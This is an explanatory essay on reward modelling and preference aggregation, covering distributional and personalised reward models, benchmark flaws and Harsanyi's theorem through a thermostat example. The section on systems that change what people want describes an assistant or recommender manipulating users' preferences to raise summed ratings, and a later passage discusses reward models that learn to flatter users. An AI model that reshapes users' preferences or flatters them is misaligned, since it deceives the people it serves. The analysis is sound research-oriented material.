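When nobody has recorded the context, a reward model can still learn that something is missing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, who also proved that standard training ranks options by their Borda scores, proposed giving each option a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version of their method, each option has a mean μ and a spread σ, and

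$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability, much as the logistic function does in the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose a chatbot's reply has a mean score of 5 and is compared with a worse reply with a mean of 3 and a better one with a mean of 7, each with a spread of 1. If the first reply's spread is 1, it beats the worse reply 92% of the time and the better one 8% of the time. If its spread is 4, the figures are 69% and 31%. Training can therefore detect a wide spread, because the reply loses to worse replies and beats better ones more often than it would with a narrow spread. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, this spread doesn't vanish as the data grow.

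In their main experiment, Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had chosen the more helpful of two replies and others the more harmless. The researchers combined the two sets without giving the model the instruction each rater had received. They calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies' means. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the combination, so the method detected that the instruction was missing.

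They also tested whether the spread could help against jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of such prompts. A second version of their method, which assigns a probability to each of several score levels, did so for 32% when it compared average scores, but for only 13% when it compared the scores at the bottom 1% of each reply's range. With this comparison, its accuracy in judging helpfulness on harmless prompts was 66%, against 68% for the standard model.

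This caution works when low scores represent danger, but it can cause problems when an option is valuable only in some circumstances. Suppose a resident badly needs 23 degrees when ill and mildly dislikes it otherwise. The scores for that setting will vary widely, and if the model fits a symmetrical curve to them, the high scores from periods of illness will lower the bottom of the estimated range as much as strong dislike would. A cautious assistant would then avoid 23 degrees even when the resident is ill.

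Later models allow the range to take other shapes. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a model whose scores can cluster around several values, so it can represent conflicting judgements. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that its model's score distributions had several peaks more often on examples where human raters disagreed more. Two separate peaks suggest two contexts or two groups of raters more strongly than one broad peak does, because a broad peak might be noise.

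However, comparisons alone don't determine the size of the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that doubling every mean and every spread leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A spread of 4 therefore means nothing by itself. The r² figures avoid this problem because doubling everything multiplies both parts of the ratio by the same factor.

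Fang and colleagues address this by adding two coarse labels to each reply, recording whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Suppose "acceptable" starts at a score of 4 and "good" at 6. If a reply is rated at least acceptable 84% of the time and good 16% of the time, its mean score must be 5 and its spread about 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 5 but the spread is about 2. The method beat the alternatives on four datasets with split votes. But the researchers took the coarse labels from other reward models and AI judges, so the measured spread partly depends on how those systems rate quality.

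### Using context as an input

The spread in a person's choices shows that a preference varies, but not when. Suppose a resident chooses 17 degrees after exercise and 20 after a day at a desk, and the two kinds of day are equally common. A model that receives the day's activity as an input can predict the right temperature every evening. Without that input, it can learn only that the resident chooses each temperature half the time.

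Researchers have tried several ways of supplying context. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several Bradley–Terry models, each meant to represent a different group's preferences, and weights them according to the prompt. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) learns a whole distribution of preferences for each context, so the model can use the context it observes while still representing factors it doesn't observe. In tests, this method predicted the distribution of choices in new contexts more accurately than four alternatives.

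More context about a user doesn't guarantee better answers. In the study of chatbot memories, when researchers told the chatbot to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the reply that used them in 38.7% of comparisons and the reply that didn't in 41.9%. When they told it to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. A reward model trained on people's judgements of such replies predicted their strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, compared with 59.6% for an AI judge given the same memories. The system therefore has to learn when a fact about the user matters, as well as the fact itself.

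Context models also need someone to record the right circumstances, which may be private. The two approaches work well together here because the assistant could use wide spreads to find the few choices that depend on something unknown, ask the resident about those, and store only the answers that improve its predictions. For example, if the resident's choice depends on exercise, the assistant has no reason to monitor their mood.

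### One person as several selves

Context can't resolve every conflict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Even an exact account of what she wanted on each occasion may not determine what the assistant should do. One approach is to treat Alice at different times as different people with conflicting preferences, and ask whose preferences the assistant should follow.

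If the assistant defers to Alice's present self, it orders the fast food. This respects her control over her own life and lets her correct the assistant when it misunderstands her. But she asked for the restriction because she expected to be tempted, and always deferring to her present self makes such commitments impossible. It also gives no weight to the preferences of her later selves, who will live with the effects on her health.

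The assistant could instead follow the informed preferences of Alice's reflective self. It then has to work out which of her requests comes closest to them. The kidney study counts against simply trusting her later or slower answers, because later answers may come from tiredness and people who took longer to answer were slightly less consistent. Carroll and colleagues add that choosing one set of preferences as the correct one is a moral judgement.

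Serving a privileged set of preferences can also leave the person unhappy. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to become a poet, whether or not he would enjoy it. An assistant that serves this ambition persuades him to become one, but he dislikes the life. If the assistant still judges by the original ambition, it will keep encouraging him to write.

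A weighted average gives every self some influence. Suppose a resident rates 17 degrees at 10 and 20 degrees at 4 while planning the month's budget, but rates them at 2 and 9 in the evening. With equal weights, 20 wins by 6.5 to 6. If the planning self gets 60% of the weight, 17 wins by 6.8 to 6. The outcome depends on weights that the data can't justify, and on whether a 10 means as much to the planning self as to the evening self. Giving recent choices more weight is reasonable after a considered change of mind, but it also favours the person's current mood.

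People also have preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences, such as wanting to care less about luxury. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has proposed using these to combine everything a person wants. His proposal starts from "partial preferences", which are simple comparisons within a person's mental model of a situation, such as "I'd rather be warm than cold". *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”* summarises the method as sorting partial preferences by level and combining them from the top down, updating the procedure after each level, to produce a single utility function.

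Meta-preferences influence ordinary preferences without automatically overruling them. Suppose a resident's wish for comfort has a weight of 3 and favours 20 degrees, while their wish to save money has a weight of 2 and favours 17. With these weights, the procedure chooses 20. If the resident strongly wants to be thriftier, the procedure might raise the weight on saving to 3 and cut the weight on comfort to 2.5, which would change the result to 17. A vague wish to be thriftier would change the weights less and might leave the result at 20.

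This approach distinguishes a craving from a goal that someone endorses. But meta-preferences can conflict, change and refer to one another in circles. People may also form them on the spot when asked, as they do with ordinary preferences. Armstrong's procedure combines what a person wants at roughly one moment, so it doesn't resolve conflicts between the meta-preferences Alice has on different days. It also has to extend simple comparisons to situations the person has never considered. Different ways of doing so could give different results, and there is no observable "true" utility function to check them against.

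Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would object to all four methods because they deny that preferences should be the basis of alignment. In their view, it makes more sense to ask what reasons support each of Alice's requests than to calculate how much weight each of her selves deserves.

For small, reversible decisions, following the person's present preference is still a sensible default, because a mistake does little harm and can be corrected the next day. For commitments, the assistant can let people say in advance which later requests it should resist and how they can cancel the arrangement. Alice might ask for a day's delay before her restriction ends. The assistant then needs only one explicit meta-preference, not a complete theory of what she wants, and the short delay limits the harm if her original request was the mistake.

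### When the system changes what people want

An AI system's actions can affect which future self does the judging, whereas counting votes doesn't normally change who the voters are, so the comparison with a group of people fails in this important respect.

Suppose the thermostat assistant tries to maximise a resident's total evening ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10. The resident prefers 20 degrees, but the old boiler can't hold that temperature steadily, so the resident rates each evening 7. The boiler can hold 17 degrees perfectly. The resident would hate this and rate the first five evenings 2, then get used to it and rate every later evening 9.

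| Evenings the assistant plans for | Total at 20 °C | Total after switching to 17 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 49 | 28 |
| 30 | 210 | 235 |

An assistant that plans a month ahead therefore lowers the temperature. It can do this without intending to manipulate the resident, because changing the resident's preferences is another way to raise the total. At the end of the month the resident is truly satisfied, although they would have refused the plan at the start.

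Carroll and colleagues proved a general version of this for simple cases in which one action permanently switches a person from one set of preferences to another. If the person can be more satisfied on average after the switch than they could ever be without it, a system that adds up satisfaction as it occurs will make the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead. They argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have this kind of objective, because these systems add up clicks and each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

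The changed person's approval doesn't settle whether the change was good. In another of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he doesn't want to see, so the first one scores −100. Once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, each further one scores +100, and the total is positive after three. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to like them, while the converted Bob would want it always to show them, even if he stopped believing. But the scores could be the same for a teacher who introduces a reluctant student to a subject they come to love, so the scores alone can't distinguish education from manipulation.

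Shortening a system's planning horizon removes its incentive to change users' preferences slowly, but not its incentive to change them quickly. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click has an incentive to use clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can account for the resulting loss of trust. Changing whose preferences are used to score the outcome doesn't solve the problem either.

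| Whose preferences count | Reason to choose them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person before the system acts | The system gains nothing directly by changing their mind | It may entrench old preferences, or lead them into a life they dislike, as with Derek |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | It rewards any influence that leaves them pleased |
| The person they would have become without the system | Natural changes of mind still count | It gives up on helping them to improve on that path, and can still reward harmful influence |
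| The present self at each moment, with all influence forbidden | It rules out manipulation | The system may be unable to do anything useful |
| Every self who could arise, all of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | No self ends up worse off | Often only inaction qualifies, as it does for Bob |

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives and found serious flaws in all of them. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The system in these examples already knows everyone's preferences and how they change, so better measurement wouldn't remove the conflict, which makes the result more worrying.

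Designers can measure how much a system influences a person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues define this influence as the difference from how the preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. A company could estimate it by giving some randomly chosen users a version that doesn't adapt to them and comparing how both groups' preferences change. The comparison wouldn't show whether a change was welcome, so the company would also need to ask people beforehand which changes they want. For example, someone who signs up for a running coach may hope to start enjoying exercise, but someone who asks a thermostat to keep them comfortable probably hasn't agreed to get used to the cold.

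## Modelling each person from a small amount of data

A new resident of the house chooses 17 degrees over 20 on the first three evenings. That could be a firm preference, but someone who picks 17 only 60% of the time would choose it three times in a row more than one time in five. The assistant can wait for more evidence or use what it knows about other people. Chatbot developers often can't wait. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised reward models on PRISM data from 1,287 people, who had held about six conversations each.

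A simple way to borrow is to treat the average of other people as a fixed number of extra answers, k. If the resident has given n answers, then

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n \times \text{own share} + k \times \text{group share}}{n+k}.$$

Suppose 30% of people in similar homes choose 17, and k is 6. The estimated chance that the newcomer prefers 17 is 40% after they choose it once, 48% after two choices, 53% after three and 88% after thirty. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the average. It keeps one careless button press from changing the estimate too much. The value of k should be small where tastes vary widely, because other people's answers are then poor evidence about the newcomer.

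This protection disadvantages people with rare preferences the most. If only 5% of people in similar homes choose 17, the newcomer has to choose it six times before the estimate passes 50%. More elaborate designs use other people's data in different ways, but they all involve the same trade-off.

### Clusters and hidden variables

One design sorts people into clusters and fits one reward model to each. The algorithm starts with a rough grouping, fits a Bradley–Terry model to each group's comparisons, moves each person to the group whose model best predicts their choices, and repeats until few people move. A newcomer then has to answer only enough questions to identify the right cluster. Suppose two clusters are equally large, and members of the first choose 17 over 20 in 90% of cases, while members of the second do so in 20%. If a newcomer chooses 17 twice, the odds that they belong to the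 first cluster are 0.81 to 0.04, or a 95% chance. The drawback is that everyone in a cluster gets the same model, including people who fit it only in some respects.

Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces clusters with a hidden variable: a short list of numbers that represents what is distinctive about a person's choices. A neural network called the encoder uses a few of the person's comparisons to produce a probability distribution over these numbers, with a mean and a spread. The reward model takes the numbers as an extra input alongside the reply. Developers train the encoder and reward model together on data from many people, so neither needs retraining for a new person.

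When each person supplies little data, the encoder can end up giving everyone nearly the same distribution, which makes the hidden variable useless. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, cite research that found this problem in VPL. In their own method, each comparison produces a separate estimate, and more certain estimates count for more. If one comparison suggests a value of 2 with a variance of 1, and another suggests 4 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is

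$$\frac{2/1+4/4}{1/1+1/4} = 2.4,$$

and its variance falls to 0.8. The method then compares the person's distribution with several reference distributions learned from everybody, and gives the nearest ones the most influence on the person's scores.

### Shared components with personal weights

Lee and colleagues' method belongs to a family that builds each person's reward model from the same parts. Person u's score for reply y to prompt x is

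$$r_u(x,y) = w_{u,1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{u,K}\,\phi_K(x,y),$$

where the K components φ are the same for everyone and only the weights w are personal. A well-known example is LoRe, short for low-rank reward modelling. In the thermostat's case, the two components might be comfort and saving.

| | Comfort | Saving | Ann's score (weights 0.7 and 0.3) | Ben's score (weights 0.3 and 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
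| 17 °C | 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| 20 °C | 7 | 4 | 6.1 | 4.9 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, Ann has a 91% chance of choosing 20 and Ben has a 79% chance of choosing 17. Since each person's weights add up to 1, the assistant has to learn only one number per person. The two settings score equally when comfort has a weight of 0.44, so a single choice of 17 suggests that Ben's weight on comfort is lower. The assistant can learn from other people how each setting scores for comfort and saving, and so predict Ben's opinion of settings he has never tried.

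LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, which makes it harder to model people with opposite tastes. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) allow negative weights and split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. They tested both methods on 60 artificial users who often had opposite tastes. With one component, LoRe predicted 51% of choices and their method predicted 89%. With two, LoRe caught up, because one component could be the reverse of the other. Splitting the weights also lets researchers test how much personalisation helps, by setting every personal deviation to zero and measuring how much accuracy falls.

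Cai and colleagues focus on the weights a new user starts with. During training, their algorithm uses a tenth of each user's data to adjust the starting weights to that user, then measures the errors on the rest. It then changes the starting weights and the components so that the next adjustment will work better, with users who have large errors influencing these changes more.

### Adapting at the time of use

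A language model can also adapt to a user without a separate profile if the developer puts the user's past comparisons into its prompt. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the predictions of reward models that work this way depend on which replies the user preferred. The researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the user's history, so that it described someone with the opposite tastes. Only 14% of the models' initially correct predictions changed.

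The models did use the history, since including it raised one model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as the topics a user had asked about, instead of the user's preferences.

Their alternative stores each past comparison in a small set of the network's internal weights, raising the scores of replies that resemble the chosen one and lowering the scores of replies that resemble the rejected one. With this method, swapping the labels changed 78% of the correct predictions. A good model needn't reach 100%, because some replies are better for almost everyone.

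*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can keep making wrong predictions about a new person no matter how many of their choices it reads. The network averages the choices and applies a fixed linear conversion, but the relationship between those averages and the person's preferences is curved. Sun and colleagues conclude that choices between two options aren't enough, and propose adding response time, since people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference.

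The theorem supports only the narrower conclusion that this particular network fails to extract a person's weights from their choices. The choices do contain that information, because if the Bradley–Terry model holds, as assumed, fitting it directly to enough varied comparisons from one person would recover their weights. Response time could still be valuable when there are only a few choices.

### Learning values that people can inspect

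The components in LoRe don't come with names like "comfort" and "saving". Eldagla and colleagues point out that, without LoRe's restriction on the weights, an algorithm can blend the components differently without changing any prediction, so a single component has no fixed meaning. Naming a pattern afterwards is also unreliable. They estimated the direction for repetition in a reward model's internal representation twice, using texts by a different language model each time, and the two directions partly opposed each other.

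*Value-system learning* instead starts with named values. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two steps. An algorithm first learns what each value means in a given setting from examples of which option serves that value better. It then finds the weights on those values that best explain one person's behaviour. In the paper's example, a driver chooses between two routes and gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. The routes' scores on these values are negative because they represent the time and fuel used.

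| | Efficiency | Sustainability | Total (weights 2 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The driver takes the motorway, although it is slower and efficiency has the larger weight, because the fuel it saves outweighs the extra time. The result also depends on the units. If the same journey times were recorded in units half as large, the efficiency scores would double to −3.6 and −4.2, and the same weights would favour the city centre, with a total of −9.2 against −9.6 for the motorway. A person who inspects their weights therefore needs to know what one unit of each value represents, as well as that efficiency counts double.

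With that information, Ben could see that the assistant gives saving more than twice the weight of comfort, and correct it if he disagrees. However, the method assumes that everyone roughly agrees on what each value means. That is plausible for fuel consumption but not for respect, which people in the apple-orchard experiment defined in very different ways. The algorithm may treat these different definitions as differences in how much people care about the value.

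*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* combines named values with clusters, so each cluster has its own visible weights on those values. A cluster's weights reproduced its members' individual preferences 97% of the time for 15 simulated firefighters and 91% for 28 simulated drivers, compared with 92% and 89% for an existing algorithm. But each simulated agent supplied 100 comparisons of its overall preferences and another 100 for each value before the interactive stage of training began, and few residents would answer several hundred questions about their heating.

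### Results for real and simulated users

The next table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly. Guessing would score about 50%. The shared model uses the same scores for everyone and learns from the same kind of data as the personal model.

| Dataset and test | Users | Data per user | Shared model | Personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Cai and colleagues | 1,287 real people | About 6 conversations, half of them for testing | 64.4% | 65.3% |
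| PRISM, Lee and colleagues | Real people | About 6 conversations | 60.1% | 61.8% |
| Reddit summaries, Cai and colleagues | 40 real annotators | 100 comparisons, or 50 for new users | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues | 200 real people | A median of 225 comparisons | 67% | 67% |
| PersonalLLM, Lee and colleagues | Simulated, very diverse | A small set of past comparisons | 90.4% | 95.3% |
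| PersonalLLM, Wang and colleagues | Simulated | Past comparisons | 48.8% | 61.3% |

The two PersonalLLM rows aren't comparable. A shared model scores 90% in one test and 49% in the other, so the tasks must be very different. Comparisons within a row are safer. For real people, personalisation adds between zero and two percentage points.

Even the small gains may not all come from personalisation. Cai and colleagues got their best result with a newer pretrained reward model than most competing methods used. With the older model, their method scored 64.9%. That model scored 59.5% without further training, and training it on everyone's pooled choices raised this to 64.4%. Learning what PRISM users have in common therefore added about five points, and the personal method added another half a point. A company that compared its personalised system only with the original pretrained model could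 easily credit personalisation with the whole improvement.

Eldagla and colleagues tested the personal part of the model by setting every deviation to zero. On Community Alignment, this changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and the deviations didn't improve accuracy even for people with at least 250 comparisons. On PRISM, a model fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a model fitted to somebody else. These results are stronger evidence than a comparison between two whole methods, which may differ in ways unrelated to the individual. For example, when Lee and colleagues tested their method on new PRISM users, its lead over its closest competitor was largest when it had only one comparison per person. They attribute this to patterns the method had learned from other users, which is plausible. If so, the lead doesn't show much learning about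 the individual.

A null result could also mean that the method can't detect personal preferences. To check, Eldagla and colleagues added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, with half the users favouring it and half opposing. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method could detect a strong preference with about 15 comparisons per person. It could still have missed weaker preferences or ones that the underlying reward model doesn't represent.

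They also found a formatting flaw in LoRe's published code, which stored each preferred reply as ordinary text and each rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks. The model could therefore identify the preferred reply by its lack of brackets, and its accuracy was about 98%. When both replies had the same format, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained model's.

Low accuracy on real data partly reflects people's inconsistency. Suppose people repeat only 68% of their choices, as in the small retest with chatbot queries. If they were equally likely to choose their preferred reply in every pair, that probability would be 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and a perfect model would predict 80% of their answers. If they were certain about some pairs and indifferent about the rest, a perfect model would predict only 68%. PRISM is a different dataset, so this is a rough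 guide, but 65% may be closer to the highest achievable accuracy than it looks.

### Why simulated users can flatter a method

Simulated users have known preferences, so they are useful for checking whether a method works at all. But PersonalLLM creates each simulated user by combining the scores of existing reward models in different proportions, which is the same structure that methods with shared components assume people have. Real people may care about something that none of the components captures, or weigh the same things differently when they are tired.

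Simulated users can also be unrealistically decisive. Eldagla and colleagues left out pairs that their simulated users were nearly indifferent about. This made sense for checking the method, but it removed the comparisons that real people answer least consistently. Researchers could make such tests more realistic by including close pairs, letting some answers vary at random, and generating preferences with a different formula from the one the method fits.

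For *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,830 questions from different users, together with each user's earlier questions and a list of what that user wanted from an answer. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote one answer that met those criteria and another that avoided them. The questions have a realistic background, but the users never chose between the answers.

Without any information about the user, the best model picked the intended answer 72–76% of the time, depending on the subject. With the list of criteria, it was right 98–99% of the time. Putting users' raw histories into the prompt made general reward models less accurate, but accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when a separate model first turned the history into likely criteria. The main difficulty is therefore working out what the person wants, and asking for two or three criteria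 might work better than inferring them from old conversations. But the 98–99% figure is too optimistic for ordinary use, because the answers were written to match or avoid the same criteria that the model received.

The benchmark isolates personal preference less cleanly than Ma and colleagues suggest. Human judges rated the rejected answers 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for helpfulness on a five-point scale, so a model could often find the intended answer by picking the generally better one. A simple program that used only the frequency of words such as "the" and "of" was right 61–65% of the time.

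Accuracy on the benchmark is also a weak guide to how useful a reward model will be. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to choose the best of 16 answers, then scored the chosen answers against users' criteria. The answers chosen by the least accurate model scored second highest.

### Four failures and how to expose them

A personalised model can serve a new user worse than a shared one. PReF, another method with shared components and personal weights, predicted 94.4% of choices by simulated users in its training data but only 81.1% of choices by new ones, for whom a shared model scored 90.5%. To check for this problem, researchers should keep some people out of training entirely and compare the two models after 5, 10, 25 and 50 examples from each person. When Eldagla and colleagues ran this comparison with real people, the personal model scored 65.4% after five examples and 66.1% after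 fifty, while the shared model scored 66.6% throughout. A developer who gets similar results should use the shared model. Researchers can also swap the labels in a user's history to detect a model that seems personal but treats everyone as average.

An overall average can also hide low accuracy for people whose rare preferences the model has pulled towards the majority. Cai and colleagues therefore reported accuracy for the worst-served tenth of users, which was about 38% on PRISM, well below chance. Giving difficult users more weight in training raised this figure by less than one point.

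Some of that shortfall is due to chance. The standard split of PRISM leaves a median of 15 test comparisons per person. With that many comparisons, even if the model's true accuracy were 65% for every user, the unluckiest tenth would score about 43%. A better test uses half of each person's test comparisons to identify the worst-served users and the other half to measure their accuracy. If accuracy is still low on the second half, the model is consistently failing those people. Repeated questions can then show whether they have unusual preferences or just answer inconsistently. This matters because only people with unusual preferences would benefit from more weight in training.

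Stereotyping is harder to detect because it can raise average accuracy. Suppose 70% of residents over 65 prefer 20 degrees to 17. A model given only a resident's age will predict 20 for everyone in this group and be right 70% of the time, but it will be wrong about everyone in the group who prefers 17. Researchers should report accuracy separately for people who disagree with most of their demographic group. They can also test whether the prediction changes when they alter a person's recorded age but keep the same past choices. Age is reasonable evidence on the first evening, but if it still changes the prediction after thirty consistent choices, the model is giving it too much weight.

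Accuracy in predicting a user's ratings can't show whether a reward model has learned to flatter them. If a user gives high ratings to replies that agree with them, a model that favours agreement will predict those ratings well, and the developer may conclude that it represents the user well. A suitable test uses questions with known answers and pairs a true reply with a false one that supports the user's stated opinion. Researchers then reverse the stated opinion, keep both replies the same, and check whether the model changes which reply it scores higher. Personalisation can reasonably affect a reply's tone, length and examples, but it shouldn't affect which answer the model treats as true.

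## Comparing strength of preference between people

Even if the assistant could predict every choice the five residents would make, those predictions wouldn't show whether raising the temperature from 17 to 20 degrees helps the two who want warmth more than it hurts the other three. For that, the assistant would also need an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that something matters more to one person than to another.

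A ranking doesn't show how strong a preference is. One resident may rank 17 above 20 because they can't sleep in a warm house, and another because they slightly prefer wearing a jumper. Choices between gambles reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between one person's utilities, but not a unit for measuring them. For the three residents who like a cool room, utilities of 10, 4 and 0 predict the same choices between gambles as 100, 40 and 0, or 15, 9 and 5. Multiplying a person's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the predicted choices, so the unit and zero of each person's scale are arbitrary.

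The choice of zero matters under some rules but not others. Adding 10 to the utilities of both warmth-preferring residents raises every setting's total by 20, so the same setting still has the highest total. But the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst-off person does best, compares levels as well as gaps. It picks 20 degrees on the original numbers, where everyone's utility is at least 4, but 17 degrees after the addition, where everyone's is at least 10.

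Bradley–Terry scores from separately fitted models are not comparable between people, even though a gap of 1 always means a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scored option. The unit depends on each person's own inconsistency, so adding five residents' scores gives more influence to those who choose more consistently, whether or not they care more.

### One household on three scales

The table below shows the residents' utilities added up in three ways. The first row uses the original numbers. The second uses normalised numbers, with each person's scale stretched or shrunk so that their worst setting scores 0 and their best scores 1. The two residents who prefer warmth then score 17, 20 and 23 degrees at 0, 1 and 0.5. The third row uses utilities that the assistant reads from a bodily signal, which happens to be five times as strong in those two residents.

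| Scale | 17 °C | 20 °C | 23 °C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 34 | 20 | 6 | 17 |
| Every range runs from 0 to 1 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 20 |
| Two residents' signals are five times as strong | 50 | 52 | 30 | 20 |

The winner changes between the rows even though nobody's ranking or attitude to gambles does. On the original numbers, choosing 17 over 20 gives the three residents 6 more each, or 18 in total, and the other two 2 less each, or 4 in total. The result therefore flips once the two residents' numbers are multiplied by more than 18/4, or 4.5.

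A tighter wristband or more reactive blood vessels could make one person's signal larger than another's, but neither shows how much a person minds the cold. The experiments with gaze, pulse and EEG mostly tested how well a signal predicted a label for one person at a time, so they didn't need to put different people's signals on a common scale, as an assistant must before it sums them.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding

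All three rows assume that adding utilities is the right way to combine them. The best-known argument for this comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published his aggregation theorem in 1955. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three premises about lotteries, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, so the person ranks them by probability-weighted average utility.
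2. The overall ranking, which the assistant would act on, obeys the same axioms.
3. If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, the overall ranking puts it at least as high. If someone also strictly prefers it, the overall ranking puts it higher. This is the Pareto principle applied to lotteries.

From these premises it follows that the overall ranking maximises the expected value of

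$$U(x) = a_1u_1(x) + a_2u_2(x) + \dots + a_nu_n(x) + b,$$

where $u_i$ is person i's utility and every weight $a_i$ is positive.

The proof starts by listing each person's expected utility from a lottery. If two lotteries give the same list, everyone is indifferent between them, so by the third premise the overall ranking ranks them equally. The overall value of a lottery therefore depends only on this list. When a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries would give them. The overall value is also the average of the two lotteries' overall values, because the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. The same holds for unequal odds, with weighted averages. The overall value must then be a weighted sum of people's expected utilities plus a constant, because only functions of that form preserve averages in this way.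 The Pareto principle makes the weights positive.

The second premise is the most contested. Suppose only one of two equally deserving residents can have the warm bedroom. Many people think tossing a coin is better than giving the room to either of them outright, because it gives both a fair chance. But under expected utility theory, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is only as good as either outcome, so the premise rules out this preference. The economist Peter Diamond raised this objection in 1967.

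Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the theorem also requires everyone to have the same beliefs about the probabilities. Suppose Ann is sure that tonight will be frosty and Ben is sure that it won't. Both would rather bet £50 on it than not bet, so by the Pareto principle betting is better, although they agree to bet only because one of them is wrong. People who use an AI system often disagree about facts, so this condition is a serious restriction. Small departures from the Pareto principle matter less, since *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a rule with such departures is still close to a weighted sum.

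*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) cites the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums of utilities, then takes the weights as given. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the thermostat example, all three premises hold whether everyone gets a weight of 1, which selects 17 degrees, or the two warmth-preferring residents get a weight of 5, which selects 20. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out more generally that no version of the theorem can guarantee equal weights without first giving the scale of each person's utilities a meaning.

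### Whether the sum measures welfare

Harsanyi thought the theorem justified utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total welfare. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem describe how people choose between gambles and may not measure how well their lives go.

Suppose two residents get the same enjoyment from any given temperature, but one of them hates uncertainty. The cautious resident will give up a guaranteed 20 degrees for a gamble between 17 and 23 only if the chance of 17 is at least 60%, while the other accepts a 40% chance. If 17 scores 10 and 23 scores 0 for both, their utilities for 20 are 6 and 4. Harsanyi's sum then counts 20 degrees as better for the cautious resident, even though both enjoy it equally.

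John Weymark also objected that whether we are adding utilities at all depends on how we choose to label them. Suppose two people's expected utilities are 9 and 16, which sum to 25. Taking square roots gives 3 and 4 and leaves each person's ranking of lotteries unchanged. If we call the square roots the utilities instead, the overall value is 3² + 4², which is still 25 but is no longer a plain sum of utilities. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark, 2005) traces both objections to the claim that expected utility theory deals only with rankings, whereas utilitarianism requires numbers whose differences are meaningful.

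Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by starting with a traditional utilitarian, who ranks outcomes that are certain by total welfare. They suppose this person can extend the ranking to lotteries while meeting Harsanyi's conditions. Total welfare and a weighted sum of gambling-based utilities must then rank the outcomes identically. If the outcomes are varied enough, this is possible only when each person's welfare is a straight-line function of their gambling-based utility. Anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's conditions must then use a weighted sum of welfare.

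The argument depends heavily on this supposition. Someone who thinks that welfare and attitudes to risk are separate can deny that total welfare extends to lotteries in this way. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) proves a related result for a certain setting, where utility based on gambles must match utility based on comparing differences between outcomes. It acknowledges that if the two shouldn't match, one of Harsanyi's axioms may be too strong.

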